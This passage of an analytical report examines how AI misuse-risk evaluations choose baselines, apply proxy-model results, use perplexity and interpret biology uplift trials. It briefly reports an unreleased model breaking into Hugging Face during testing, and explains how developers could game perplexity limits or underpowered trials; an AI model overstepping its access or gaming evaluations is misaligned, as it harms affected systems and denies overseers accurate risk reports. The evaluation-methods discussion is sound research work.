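AI on the web helps the control group, which makes the model under test look less useful. In the invented example, 10% of novices succeeded with the internet alone and 28% with model B, so B's uplift was 18 percentage points. Suppose the evaluators had hidden AI answers from the control group, and that showing them would have raised its success rate to 16%. With the answers shown, B's uplift would have been 12 points, though B hadn't changed. The internet baseline would have become partly an existing-model baseline without anyone deciding that it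 should.

"Internet-only" needs a definition and a date. The definition should state which sites and search features were off limits, whether participants could ask other people for help, and how the evaluators handled pages written with AI. The date matters because the internet available to participants in a 2023 trial differed from the one available in a 2026 trial, even if both reports describe the control group in the same words.

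Evaluators could also give the control group an archived web from before modern chatbots. That would remove most of the AI, but the group couldn't use the search engines of that time or get answers to new questions on forums. The archive would also lack anything published since. If biologists published a much simpler method in 2024, a control group without it would do worse for a reason unrelated to AI, and the evaluators would wrongly credit the difference to the model.

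### Baselines in law and in OpenAI's rules

California and New York have written a version of the counterfactual argument into law. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the definition excludes information in a model's output that the public can also get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

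Because of the last five words, the exclusion applies if a textbook contains the information, but not if only a rival's chatbot provides it. Without those words, two companies could release equally dangerous models on the same day, and each could cite the other's model as proof that its own made no difference.

Summaries of the law tend to lose this detail. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a bill to amend it, as published by the New York State Senate, contains the same exclusion word for word as California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) correctly describes the two states' definitions as identical, but shortens the exclusion to information available "from another source". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* shortens it further, to "otherwise publicly available information". A developer who relied on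 either summary might wrongly think that the exclusion covers information available only from a competitor's chatbot.

The exclusion is also narrower than the popular argument because it covers only information. It doesn't apply when a model breaks into a computer network by itself. It probably doesn't cover help with a particular failed experiment either, since no public source contains that help in a similar form. The answer is less clear when a model combines public facts scattered across 40 papers into one clear procedure, but a court could reasonably find that the procedure was not available in a "substantially similar form".

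Neither state gives a date in this exclusion, so it covers more as people publish more. That is sensible for new research by humans, but the result is unclear for AI-written pages. An AI answer at the top of a search page comes from a foundation model and shouldn't count. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a blog, the source could be the blog or the chatbot. The purpose of the exclusion suggests the chatbot, but the wording is ambiguous, and often nobody could prove where the text came from.

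OpenAI avoids this problem by using a baseline from a fixed year. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards creating known threats. The comparison is with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The baseline therefore includes almost none of the AI help that people now take for granted, and it doesn't change when companies release new models.

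OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, so a model that repeated a discovery any biologist could read about in 2024 might appear to give novices new help. California's law would exclude the same information as soon as it was publicly accessible in a similar form. OpenAI's baseline is therefore stricter on this point, but it mixes the effect of the model with five years of ordinary scientific progress.

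A baseline date also doesn't specify how much help is too much. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the threshold could mean the model enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them. Two evaluators could agree about what the world was like in 2021 and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI uses 2021 as the baseline for some thresholds, but for AI that speeds up AI research, it compares progress with 2024. One sign of the "Critical" level is that a model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The thresholds for hacking have no dated baseline. The Critical level for hacking depends on what the model can do by itself to many well-protected systems, and that ability would be no less worrying if another model had it too.

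The 2021 baseline may not last. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Astra appeared to be reaching the Critical level for hacking. In September, OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra and linking to its 2025 announcement. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for safe training practices as still in progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated 30 October, covers the same three categories of risk as the 2025 version, so the 2021 baseline was probably still in use then. The baseline also appears in the Frontier Governance Framework, where the middle tier for weapons risks uses the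 2021 date but the lowest tier refers to search engines with no date. A model that adds little to today's AI-assisted search but a lot to the tools of 2021 could therefore fit both tiers.

| Source | Comparison | Do existing AI models count? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Any stated reference point | If the analyst includes them | None fixed |
| NTIA | Other existing technologies | Not explicit | None |
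| Frontier Model Forum | Online search, for information about weapons | Not in its example | None |
| CITP | Released models and other technology | Yes | Regular updates |
| California and New York | Public sources other than foundation models | No | None |
| OpenAI, for biology and chemistry | Tools available in 2021 | Only those from 2021 | 2021 |

### The case for using an existing model instead

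The best argument for replacing the internet as the baseline is that AI models are already available, and a criminal who can download a capable one won't limit himself to a search engine. If the new model is no more useful than one he already has, withholding it will prevent little harm and deprive everyone else of its benefits. CITP therefore argues that where existing models are similarly risky, developers should consider alternatives to delaying a release, such as helping software makers and social media companies strengthen their own defences. It also recommends updating the comparison regularly as more capable models become openly available.

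Fairness is another argument for using marginal risk. The AI Alliance relied on the NTIA's point about unduly strict restrictions when it asked NIST to adopt marginal risk. Its members include developers of open models, who have an interest in the outcome, but the point is reasonable. If regulators tolerate a risk from a closed model, they need a reason to forbid the same risk from an open one. They sometimes have a good reason, because a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall downloaded weights.

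Defenders of the internet baseline can reply that the existing model may itself be too dangerous. Comparing the new model with it takes the earlier release as a given, although a company chose to release that model and might still be able to withdraw it. Each new model could then add little measured risk while total risk kept rising. A comparison with the internet would still show this increase, provided AI is properly excluded.

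Once several models give novices substantial help, a trial that compares new models only with the open internet will flag every capable model, including one clearly weaker than a model anyone can download. Each result will be true but will no longer help anyone choose between releases.

This is a serious objection to using the internet baseline for release decisions, but a much weaker argument against safeguards. If ten models can each help a novice make a weapon, all ten need safeguards against misuse, and the tenth developer can't drop its own just because the other nine exist. An attacker blocked by one company may go to another, but some attackers will give up or make a mistake that gets them caught. When deciding on safeguards, it is therefore useful to know that the tenth model gives substantially more help than a search engine, even if it adds nothing to the other nine.

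Under its framework, OpenAI keeps 2021 as the baseline for deciding whether a model has dangerous biological capabilities, but considers rivals' models when deciding which safeguards are sufficient. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it has rigorously confirmed the facts, expects no meaningful increase in overall risk, publicly admits the change and stays more protective than the rival. Staying more protective could require very little if the rival had hardly any safeguards, so most of the protection comes from OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

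## When can a proxy model's results be applied to a new model?

Evaluators often know a good deal about an existing model, A, and very little about a new one, B. To apply A's results to B, they need an argument like this:

1. A's risk is acceptable.
2. B is no more capable than A at any task that matters for the threat profile.
3. B's access, safeguards and outside conditions are no worse than those behind the judgement about A.
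4. Therefore B's risk is acceptable.

The argument is valid. If nobody can do more with B than with A, and conditions are no worse, then B is no more dangerous than A, whose risk is acceptable. But it is hard to show that the premises are true. NIST's *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (2024), a paper on AI systems that are sometimes too dangerous or expensive to test directly, stated that using earlier results from similar systems as a proxy would be "a significant research advance".

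### Capability at every task that matters

The premise about capability covers "any task" because misuse usually takes a chain of tasks, and an average can hide the one that stops people. Suppose a project has three steps with independent chances of success. With A, novices succeed at the steps 90%, 10% and 90% of the time, so about 8% complete all three. With B, they succeed at each step 60% of the time, so about 22% complete all three. B's average is slightly lower than A's, but novices with B are more than two and a half times as likely to finish.

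Real models are better at some tasks than others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports in full on the METR and Active Site trial with 153 novices. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they struggled with cloning DNA because the models often produced wrong sequences and suggested the wrong reagents. A later model that corrected only this weakness might score about the same on a broad biology benchmark and still help a novice much more. NIST warns that performance on one task may not be reliable evidence about performance on another, even when the two seem related.

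Saturated benchmarks cause a different problem. MMLU, a test of general knowledge published in 2020, was once hard enough to distinguish between models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. If A scores 91% and B scores 92%, they may be equally capable, or B may be far better at problems harder than any on the test. A comparison is informative only if A still gets a fair number of the questions wrong. Similarly, according to NIST, biology tests that are easier than the harmful task often have limited use because leading models already match experts on them.

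Weak elicitation can make the stronger of two models score lower. Users have had years to find the best prompts for the older model, A, while evaluators of the new model, B, may have had two weeks. If A scores 60% with excellent prompts and B scores 58% with ordinary ones, B may well be the stronger model. NIST advises evaluators to allow for any extra effort an attacker could make. In a proxy comparison, evaluators should also make a similar effort with both models. Giving both the same prompt isn't enough if someone developed that prompt for A.

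Models that seem alike in conversation can also perform differently when given tools. NIST cites joint pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes in which models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python code and use bioinformatics software. Evaluators should therefore test both the proxy and the new model with the tools that users could realistically connect to them.

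### Access, safeguards and what has changed since

Even if B is no more capable than A, it can be more dangerous because of how it is released. Suppose both developers left data on viruses out of training, but A is available only through a monitored service, while anyone can download B's weights. NIST points out that someone who steals a model's weights can train it on the missing data. Someone who downloads them can do the same. B's developer should therefore compare A as its owner serves it with B as an attacker could modify it.

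Hong and colleagues' trial avoided part of this problem because participants used models with no safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched on. Its results don't depend on filters that a later model might lack, so they are easier to apply to a downloadable model than a record of safe use behind such filters would be.

Outside conditions matter because a model is only one part of an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. If they screened less carefully than they did when evaluators assessed A, the same help from a model would lead to more harm. NIST asks developers to update their risk estimates when such changes make society more or less vulnerable.

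A's risk can also rise while its weights stay the same, as users discover better prompts and tools. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training in using language models, and people with two more years of practice might get more out of the same models.

### NIST's example of models A and B

In NIST's example of proxy comparison, model A provides "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis" in laboratory studies, model B shows "significantly lower performance" on troubleshooting questions, and B's developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. The example fails because that conclusion depends on A's risk being acceptable, and the laboratory studies indicate that it isn't.

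As worded, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the danger threshold is an uplift of 10 percentage points over the internet. If A's uplift is 25 points, B could do much worse on the questions and still provide 15, which is above the threshold. The developer would have learned only that B is less dangerous than A.

The inference would be sound if the laboratory studies had found A's uplift insufficient. For example, if A provides 6 points of uplift and B provides no more than A, then B's uplift must also be below 10. NIST may have meant to write "insufficient", since the rest of the passage makes sense with that word.

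A more charitable reading of the wording is that A only just reaches the threshold and B is so much weaker that it must fall short. That could be a good argument, but the developer would need to know how quickly uplift falls as the troubleshooting score falls. Studies of A alone can't show this, so the developer would need both a troubleshooting score and a laboratory result for at least one other model, preferably one found to be below the threshold.

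The word "significantly" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the gap is large or only that chance is unlikely to explain it. On a benchmark with 5,000 questions, the difference between scores of 68% and 70% is statistically significant, but a gap that small would offer little reassurance if the risk involved a virus.

The corrected example still assumes that a model that answers fewer troubleshooting questions gives people no more help in the laboratory, and that the studies showed A's uplift to be insufficient. Failing to find any uplift would not be enough to show this.

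### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 77 novices with language models completed the core laboratory work, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), but so few people in either group succeeded that results like these would be unsurprising even if the models made quite a large difference to the success rate.

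Novices with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those with the internet alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a ratio of 2.62 would mean that about 17% succeed with a model. The trial is therefore compatible with models hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling the number who succeed.

The smaller an uplift trial is, the more likely it is to find no significant difference, whatever the model can do. A developer could therefore run a tiny trial and present that result as good news. This is why NIST wants uplift studies to be large enough "to rule out concerning effect sizes". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state clearly what their uplift experiments had the statistical power to detect.

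*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that studies of this kind can't rely on traditional statistical significance. It recommends combining the numbers with observations of how people worked, which can reveal progress that the final success rate misses. In Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 monitored steps. But the argument from A to B needs an upper limit on uplift, which observations can't set.

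### Non-inferiority margins

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a new drug that is cheaper or has fewer side effects works almost as well as the standard one. Because no trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, the researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept as "no worse", and test whether the true loss is smaller than that.

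In misuse evaluation, "worse" means that the new model helps people more with something harmful. The evaluators would proceed as follows:

1. Before the trial, fix the largest acceptable increase in the success rate, say 5 percentage points.
2. Randomly give some participants A and others B, and measure the difference in success rates.
3. Calculate the 95% confidence interval for the difference.
4. Accept B as no worse than A only if the whole interval lies below 5 points.

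In the invented example, 25% of novices succeed with A and 28% with B. With 200 people in each group, the difference is 3 ± 8.6 points, an interval of about −6 to 12. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant. It also extends well beyond 5, so the evaluators haven't shown that B is no worse. At the same success rates, the trial would have needed about 3,700 people per group for B to pass. If both groups had succeeded 25% of the time, about 580 per group would have been enough.

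An equivalence test sets a limit on both sides, so B would also fail if it were much less helpful than A. Evaluators of misuse risk don't usually need the lower limit, because it isn't a concern if the new model is worse at helping criminals.

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, the largest increase in success that evaluators will accept, so they must fix it before they see the data. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the upper limit for the ratio of success rates was 2.62, which would have passed with a margin of 3 but failed with a margin of 2, the figure Anthropic used for its trials with experts. Statistics can't determine the right margin, because it depends on how serious the harm would be. An increase of 5 percentage points might be tolerable for a minor fraud but not for a pandemic.

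A careless trial can also make two models look alike. If participants ignore their assigned model, or people with B share its answers with people who have A, the groups' results will move closer together. If the task is so hard that nobody succeeds with either model, the measured difference will be zero and the confidence interval misleadingly narrow. These flaws help evaluators who hope to find no difference, whereas in most research they make the hoped-for result harder to get. Evaluators therefore need evidence that their trial could have detected a difference. They could include a model already known to be much more helpful and check that participants do better with it.

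### Joining two trials together

Suppose nobody has compared B with the internet, but one trial has compared A with the internet and another has compared B with A. Medical statisticians often have to combine trials like this. *The Results of Direct and Indirect Treatment Comparisons in Meta-Analysis of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Bucher et al., 1997) describes a method for comparing two treatments that have each been tested against the same third treatment. Here both trials include A, so evaluators can estimate B's advantage over the internet by adding B's advantage over A to A's advantage over the internet.

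If the trials are independent, the half-width of the new interval is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two original half-widths. With 200 people per group, that gives √(7.3² + 8.6²), or about 11.3.

| Comparison | Difference in success rate | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A against the internet | 15 ± 7.3 | 8 to 22 |
| B against A | 3 ± 8.6 | −6 to 12 |
| B against the internet, indirect | 18 ± 11.3 | 7 to 29 |
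| B against the internet, direct | 18 ± 7.5 | 11 to 25 |

The indirect and direct estimates are both 18 points, but the direct one is much more precise and needs only one trial of 400 people instead of two trials with 800 in total. For the indirect estimate to be as precise, each of the four groups in its two trials would need about 460 people, or more than 1,800 in total. The indirect method saves money only when the trial of A already exists and someone needs to compare B with A anyway.

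The interval of ± 11.3 also accounts only for chance variation, and the method assumes that the trials are comparable. They should use similar participants, tasks, time limits and scoring, and the same version of A. Suppose the second trial recruited biology students, of whom 45% succeeded with A and 48% with B. B's advantage over A would still be 3 points, so the sum would still be 18, but nobody would know how well those students would have done with the internet alone. The difference in A's success rate, 25% in the first trial and 45% in the second, would be a warning sign that the trials weren't comparable.

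Medical trials have the same problem, even though they tend to be more uniform than AI trials. Bucher and colleagues tried their method on two treatments that prevent a form of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison suggested a much bigger difference than the direct trials did, and the researchers advised using direct comparisons where possible.

Few of the published uplift trials would be easy to combine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They include laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants, a study of 57 novices who worked only on computers, and a study in which small teams planned attacks. Some researchers tested for significant differences, and others only described what happened. Combining such different results would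 give a precise-looking number that meant very little.

### Do benchmark scores predict uplift?

Evaluators usually have no human trials of the new model. They have benchmark scores for both models and human results for the proxy, and they assume that a gap in scores corresponds to a gap in what people achieve with the models. Recent evidence suggests that this connection is weak.

Benchmark scores are most closely linked to how much a model helps people when those people do benchmark-like tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. But on a test that required long answers, the scores were statistically similar, at 53.4% with models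 and 58.2% without. A novice can copy a model's answer to a short question, but may gain much less from a model when producing a long piece of work.

The connection looks weaker still in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose models that performed well on relevant biology benchmarks, where leading models outperform experts, yet they detected no increase in the number of novices who completed the work. They concluded that there was a gap between computer benchmarks and real-world usefulness. The models may still have helped, since the researchers estimated from all the tasks pooled together that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). But nobody could have predicted so modest an effect from the models' expert-level scores.

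These studies compare people with and without models, but a proxy comparison requires evidence about what happens when one model replaces another. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did short professional tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, but the quality of the work people did with them hardly changed from one generation to the next. People did work faster, by about 8% for each year of progress in the models.

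Merali's explanation is that people stop once their work is good enough. If so, a large gap in benchmark scores could correspond to almost no gap in the quality of what users produce. But the result may not apply to attackers. Merali paid a bonus for any grade of 5 or more out of 7, so participants had little reason to aim for a 7. Work that would earn a 5 isn't enough to grow a virus, so someone trying to do that has every reason to keep asking the model for help. The study also covered only office tasks that took about 26 minutes and were done with text-only chatbots.

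Users differ as well. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people's skill at solving problems alone and their skill at working with AI both affect how well they do with a model, and that the two skills are only moderately related. A benchmark that tests a model by itself can't measure the second skill. In another dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. Two models with the same overall score may therefore help people with different problems.

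Low scores are still better evidence than high ones. If a model can't answer basic troubleshooting questions even after careful elicitation, a novice is unlikely to get much useful help from it. NIST therefore recommends using cheap tests to indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. It also suggests building benchmarks around the abilities that mattered most in laboratory trials. After Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, evaluators could compare how often two models recommend the right sequences and reagents, which would be more informative than another general biology exam.

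### Perplexity as a single measure of similarity

Proxies would be much easier to choose and check if one number showed how similar two models were. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one candidate, perplexity, for a related purpose. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

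Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better.

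Log-perplexity has no ceiling like the one that made MMLU useless, and it has tracked large advances. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

But developers measure it on the model that comes out of pre-training, before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected that it doesn't register anything that reinforcement learning adds. He compared loss with a capability index on which higher scores are better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduced these figures for four OpenAI models:

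| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An evaluator who used GPT-4o as a proxy for o3 because their losses matched would have missed a 22-point gap on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of this gap to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but were 10 points apart. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

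The blogger thezvi (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. By this measure alone, GPT-4 would have been an excellent proxy for GPT-5.2.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because developers split text into tokens in different ways, which affects the loss, and each company measures its models on its own data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI tested its 13 models on text from its own codebase. Similar losses on that text suggest that two models predict OpenAI's code equally well, but are poor evidence about whether they can explain why a cell culture died.

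Developers could also manipulate a model's perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would seem to be the worst model. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support limits on perplexity as one part of a broader set of rules.

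Pachocki had acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including that companies are difficult to compare and that the effect of later training is missing. Kaplan wants to use several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A proxy comparison would also have to include the tasks in the threat profile, because a model can match another on those three measures and still be better at virology.

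Loss is more useful as a warning that a proxy is out of date. Equal losses don't show that two models are equally capable, but if a new model has a much lower loss than a proxy from the same developer on the same data, there is good reason to doubt that the proxy's results still apply. Cotra and colleagues calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of this acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. If the acceleration is real, OpenAI's models now improve as much on this measure in one year as they would have in seven at the earlier pace, and proxies go out of date correspondingly faster.

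## How does the choice of control group change measured uplift?

Evaluators have to run trials with people to measure how much a model helps them, because loss and benchmark scores measure only the model. In most of the main trials, the control group had the internet but no chatbot. Very few trials have included a group with an older model. A new model can look very helpful compared with the internet alone but barely more helpful than an older model.

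### Trials of written work

RAND and OpenAI published the first well-known uplift trials in early 2024. RAND had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly worse and teams with the other slightly better. OpenAI gave written biology tasks to 50 experts and 50 students, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. None of these differences was statistically significant. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because Google had not yet added AI answers to ordinary searches and today's models are far stronger.

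Anthropic's 2025 trial also tested planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The controls had only "basic internet resources", while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes the uplift in Anthropic's trials of this kind as notable, and as one reason the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. But in groups this small, one unusually able person can shift the average a great deal.

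The 57 novices in *LLM Novice Uplift* worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with models or without. Controls had to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI answers. Participants with models could consult several and check one against another.

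On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. Novices with models also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts took, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models gave no detectable advantage on the virology task that required long answers, but the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper for that task, so the controls didn't have to find it. Giving the control group better sources can make a model look less useful, even when those sources contain no AI.

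Anthropic came closest to testing both baselines at once in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on testing published with the model. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology project. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

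The biologists made 4.3 critical errors on average with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic called the protocols written with Mythos Preview "significantly better" than those of the internet group, but only better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0 errors over five runs, so the biologists didn't clearly improve on its work.

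The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 may partly reflect refusals by Opus 4.6, because Anthropic specified that the Mythos Preview group used a version without safeguards but didn't say whether the Opus 4.6 group did. Anthropic also listed an earlier trial in which people made 5.6 errors with Opus 4.5. That group could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, which may be part of the reason Opus 4.6 looked worse than Opus 4.5.

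In June 2026, Anthropic reported further exercises in the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a chemistry exercise, people with doctorates in other fields got significant uplift from Mythos 5 compared with an internet-only group. In a biology exercise, five teams of three planned a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps. Self-reported uplift is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because participants have to guess how they would have done without the model.

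A third exercise had no control group. Two-person teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours designing a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The implied time saving is large but unreliable, because experts can be badly wrong about what people would achieve without a model. Before they knew the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of its internet group would complete the core work, but only 6.6% did.

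### Trials in a laboratory

There were good reasons to expect a large effect in that trial. As METR noted, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues' 153 novices worked alone on five laboratory tasks for 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

The researchers blocked chatbots, email, messaging and AI answers in search results for the control group, who could read forums but not post on them. Four of the 76 controls still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The other group had the same internet access plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once those came out in August 2025. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models, and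 no group was limited to older ones.

Models gave no detectable advantage on the core work as a whole. They seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of controls (P = 0.059). Among people who attended almost every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The second result is statistically significant, but it leaves out the people who gave up, and having a model may have affected who did. Novices with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

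A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees new to laboratory work, also found no significant difference between people with an AI model and people with only the internet.

| Trial | Were AI answers in search available to controls? | Group with an older model? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial, 2025 | Not specified | None listed | Notable uplift |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | No | No | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
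| Hong and colleagues | No | No | 5.2% completed the core work with models, 6.6% without |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Not specified | Yes, Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, chemistry | Not specified | None listed | Significant uplift over the internet |

Anthropic does not specify whether the internet-only biologists in its trials could read AI answers above their search results. If they could, the trials understate how much its models add to an internet without AI.

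### Why written and physical work give different results

Models have given people much clearer advantages in written work than in the laboratory, partly because graders can reward a good plan that nobody could carry out. Anthropic warned that there would be a significant gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out. In a laboratory, a novice must also do each step by hand, and a mistake can waste days of work.

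The control group is probably stronger in the laboratory too. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial could watch YouTube, and both rated it more helpful than any single model. A video can show how an experienced person handles cells, which is hard to convey in text. The internet therefore already provides much of what a novice needs for physical work, which leaves less for a model to add.

Using a model well also takes skill. Forty per cent of the novices with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Novices who used models more did no better at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

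*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, 2026) found that much of the novices' trouble started before the hands-on work. The task it examined began with choosing the right materials from a supplied set, which novices could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had made practical skill look like the main obstacle. According to that analysis, 56 people with models requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded at the task, a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part.

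The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues attributed part of this to bad advice from the models. They also said that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. The gap between written and physical work may therefore be partly due to the limitations of mid-2025 models.

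### When the control group has an existing model

If the control group has an existing model, the trial measures the gain from upgrading. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot unrelated to misuse, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

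The pilot had no group without a model, so its 1.8-fold speedup over Opus 4.6 doesn't show how much faster Fable 5 makes people than they would be without AI. That speedup would be about 3.6-fold if Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed, but only 1.8-fold if Opus 4.6 gave no help.

In the invented example, 10% of novices succeed with the internet, 25% with the existing model, A, and 28% with the new model, B. A trial comparing B with A would not measure the 15 percentage points that A had already added.

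Measured uplift can also be larger against an existing model than against the internet. If A gave bad advice so confidently that only 5% of novices succeeded with it, B's success rate would be 23 points higher than A's but only 18 points higher than the internet's. This is plausible because one of the models RAND tested seemed to make plans slightly worse, though that could have been chance.

The size of the gain also depends on which existing model the evaluators choose. A company has an incentive to compare its new model with an old one when it wants to advertise progress, and with the strongest model it can find when it wants to show that a release adds little risk.

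### Why small upgrades need enormous trials

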